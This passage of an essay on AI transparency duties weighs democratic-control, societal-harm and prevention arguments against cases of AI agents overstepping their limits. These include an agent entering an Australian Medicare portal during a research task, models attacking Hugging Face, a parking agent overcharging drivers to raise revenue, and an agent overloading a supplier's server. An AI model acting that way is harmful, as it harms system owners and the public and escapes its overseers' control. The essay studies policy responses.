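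Lazar requires only that explanations be available on demand, and they can describe a whole system rather than each decision. They can also be given in confidence to the public's representatives, which addresses companies' fear that people will game a published algorithm. An army, for example, owes an explanation of its AI-assisted decisions to the officials who oversee it, but not to its enemies. *Explanatory Publics* (2023) similarly argues for a social right to explanation that goes beyond the individual rights of the person whose data a company holds.

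A critic could ask why anyone should prefer an explanation to a good result, since most patients would take the treatment that works better even if nobody knows why it works. Lazar replies that doctors can test treatments in trials and generally want their patients to recover. Governments and platforms often can't run such tests, and their interests may conflict with those of the people they govern.

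Private companies are harder to fit into the argument. Lazar distinguishes power that others use in the public's name, on its behalf, or only with its permission. A platform that removes videos to enforce copyright law acts on the public's behalf, so it owes much the same account as a government would. A company whose AI agent tidies its own database acts only with the public's permission, so its duties are much weaker.

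The Medicare case also makes it hard to identify the relevant community. OpenAI operates with the permission of Californians and Americans, but its agent entered an Australian server. Australians could reply that nobody there authorised OpenAI to do this, which makes their complaint stronger. Still, one intrusion into a statistics portal gave OpenAI hardly any control over their lives. Lazar's argument applies better to OpenAI's routine decisions about how much risk to impose on other people's systems while testing its agents. That supports regular disclosure of how the company makes these decisions, whether or not an agent has broken into anything.

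Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, bases the public's claim on harm instead of power. A biased facial recognition system can harm the person it misidentifies, and the harms to everyone in that person's position add up to a collective harm. But it also damages an interest that people of every colour share, in living in a society that treats its members equally. Individual rights protect this interest poorly, for three reasons:

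- The people harmed often don't know about it or can't prove it.
- The harm to each person may be too small to justify a lawsuit.
- Somebody may consent to a practice for personal benefit although it also affects others.

EU environmental law dealt with similar problems by giving everyone the right to request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, comment on planned projects, and challenge decisions that broke the rules. Smuha suggests the same approach to AI, along with published impact assessments and an agency to monitor AI's effects on society. *Collective Societal Risks*, by Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, makes a related complaint that EU rules leave out the cumulative effects of lawful systems.

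Smuha admits that damage to democracy is much harder to measure than an oil spill. Existing indices of the rule of law partly solve this by breaking the idea into parts that researchers can score. It is also hard to say which act should trigger a duty when the damage comes from hundreds of organisations doing the same slightly harmful thing. Assessing systems before they go into use avoids that problem, but it means examining many harmless ones.

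People have no claim to the file on a decision about someone else, but they may well have a claim to the policy behind it. Someone defending affected-person rules could reply that Ms Ortega's neighbours have no business reading about her card balances. That is right, but Lazar, Smuha and Pamuk mostly want information about systems, and Northfield could publish its lending policy without mentioning any applicant.

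### Preventing harm before anyone is affected

Capability rules usually rest on a more practical argument:

1. Some possible harms are so severe that the law should act before they happen.
2. Until they happen, nobody can identify the people they would hurt.
3. Only the developer knows enough about the model to judge the danger.
4. So the developer should have to disclose what it knows once its model has certain abilities.

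The claim about identifying victims is sounder for AI models than for older hazards. A chemical plant stays in one place, so EU law can require someone to warn its neighbours, but an agent with internet access could reach almost any server. One exception is a model that runs a single water plant, because the plant's customers are easy to find.

The claim about what developers know is only partly true. Developers know how they trained the model and what their own tests found. But the company that deploys an agent knows which passwords and databases it gave the agent, and the victim may be the first to notice the damage. Hugging Face, for example, detected OpenAI's models by itself. This argument therefore supports making developers report abilities and safeguards, but others often have better information about what an agent did.

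Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, object that a system's abilities don't determine its risk. They compare AI models to cars: inexperienced teenagers doing 90 miles an hour in small Fiats are more dangerous than careful drivers doing 10 in big Ford pickups. Likewise, a small model in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a very large one that stays in a laboratory. They want developers to disclose what data they trained on and whether it suits the intended use. For example, a model trained on North American hospital records may do badly in a rural African clinic.

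Frazier and Reddie are right about bias, unreliable answers and other everyday failures, most of which have little to do with training compute. But their analogy assumes that a person does the driving. The agent that got into the Medicare portal had a harmless research task, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were in a laboratory. A rule based only on intended use would probably have rated both projects as low risk, and details of the training data would hardly have revealed the danger. The danger came partly from the agents' abilities and partly from what they could reach, such as the open internet. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute could be a useful trigger for closer scrutiny.

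Another objection is that most capable models will never cause a disaster, so most of the reports will concern harm that never happens. As a hypothetical example, if 50 models qualified, each disclosure cost $200,000, and only one model were dangerous, the 49 unnecessary disclosures would cost $9.8 million. That would be worth spending if the fiftieth disclosure prevented a disaster, but it could do so only if a competent official read it and had the power to act.

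### Whether privacy law can govern agents

In *The ADM moment* (30 November 2026; ADM means automated decision-making), Min argued that privacy law, not AI law, will govern AI agents. One reason is that AI statutes check a system as it enters the market, while privacy law applies each time somebody processes personal data, so it can cover an agent throughout its work. The other is that if human oversight exists to catch errors, the case for it weakens as AI becomes more accurate than people. Privacy law's rules on automated decisions rest instead on self-determination, which doesn't depend on accuracy.

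There is a lot in this, since an agent's purpose can change from one hour to the next. A rejected tenant may reasonably want a human hearing even from an agency whose software is right more often than its staff. European data protection authorities have also chosen automated recruitment decisions for coordinated enforcement in 2027. (The European Commission would dispute the description of AI law, since it holds that the duties on the largest models last for a model's whole life.)

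But privacy law doesn't cover what an agent does without using personal data, as apparently happened in the Medicare portal. A bakery or a government agency also can't base a claim on individual self-determination. And supervisors have to do more than catch an agent's inaccurate judgements. They also have to stop it from exceeding its task, which may get harder as the agent becomes more capable.

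### Three thought experiments

The arguments support different parts of a transparency duty:

| Argument | Trigger | Audience | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | A high-stakes decision by an institution people can't avoid | The person concerned, with expert help | The rule, the reasons for it, and what usually changes the outcome |
| Democratic control (Lazar) | Power over others through a decision system, with no particular event needed | Citizens or their representatives | Who authorised the system, its rules and its evidence |
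| Societal harm (Smuha) | A system that could damage a shared interest | Everyone, with no need to prove harm | Impact assessments and monitoring results |
| Prevention | A dangerous ability | Left open, though secrecy favours a regulator | Test results and safeguards |

**A small harm to a million people.** A city hires a company to collect parking charges through an app. The contract requires billing by the minute. The company's AI agent, told to raise revenue, starts rounding each stay up to the next five minutes, which overcharges a million drivers by 40 cents each.

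The company has taken €400,000, but no driver has lost enough for Vredenburgh's right to apply. A free adviser could compare the drivers' cases, but hardly anyone would report a loss of 40 cents. Smuha's point about small harms describes this problem. Lazar's argument also applies, because many small impacts can add up to considerable power and the company is collecting public charges on the city's behalf.

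The specimen autonomy rule would require a notice to every driver, since the agent took money without their agreement. If each driver spent two minutes reading it, they would spend more than 33,000 hours in total, and that time is worth far more than the money taken. It would be better to tell the city, publish one notice and refund everyone automatically.

**A grave risk that causes no harm.** A laboratory tests an agent on a copy of the software that controls a dam. A mistake in the settings connects the agent to the real dam for nine days. The agent never sends a command, and an engineer finds the mistake and disconnects it. If each day carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a flood that would kill all 40,000 people in the valley, the expected number of deaths was 3.6.

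Nobody made a decision about the people in the valley, and they suffered no loss, so an affected-person rule requires nothing. The specimen rule also requires nothing, because the agent changed nothing and didn't get past an access control. A capability rule would apply only if the laboratory's model were large enough and the law covered near misses, which California's doesn't.

The prevention argument gives the clearest reason for a report, although the ability that matters here is the agent's access to the dam. With that access, a weak model could have flooded the valley too. Lazar's argument helps decide who should receive the report. Proper procedure should protect people from the risk of harm as well as from harm, and the residents can't judge whether the laboratory and the dam's operator are careful if they never hear about the nine days. The order of notification could be much the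 same as for the Medicare portal: the operator at once, a regulator soon afterwards, and the residents once the operator has closed the connection.

**Harm to a company but to no person.** A marketing firm's agent sends so many requests to a software supplier's server that the service stops for six hours. All the supplier's customers are companies, and their systems retry the next day. The supplier loses €80,000 and claims it from an insurer. No employee loses any pay.

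Vredenburgh's right belongs to individuals, so the supplier cannot claim it. One outage matters little to the political community and harms no shared interest of the kind Smuha describes. If the agent runs on a small model, the case for prevention is weak too. Yet it would be strange if the marketing firm owed the supplier no account of the outage.

Someone who damages another's property should say so, because the owner has to repair it and may want to recover the cost. Drivers who hit a parked van are expected to leave their details, whether the van belongs to a family or a supermarket. This reason doesn't depend on a theory of power or democracy, and it applies to organisations as readily as to people. It supports requiring an account when an AI system damages somebody else's system, and giving that account to the owner. The account can be short, since the owner needs only the times, the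 addresses that sent the requests and the name of a firm to bill.
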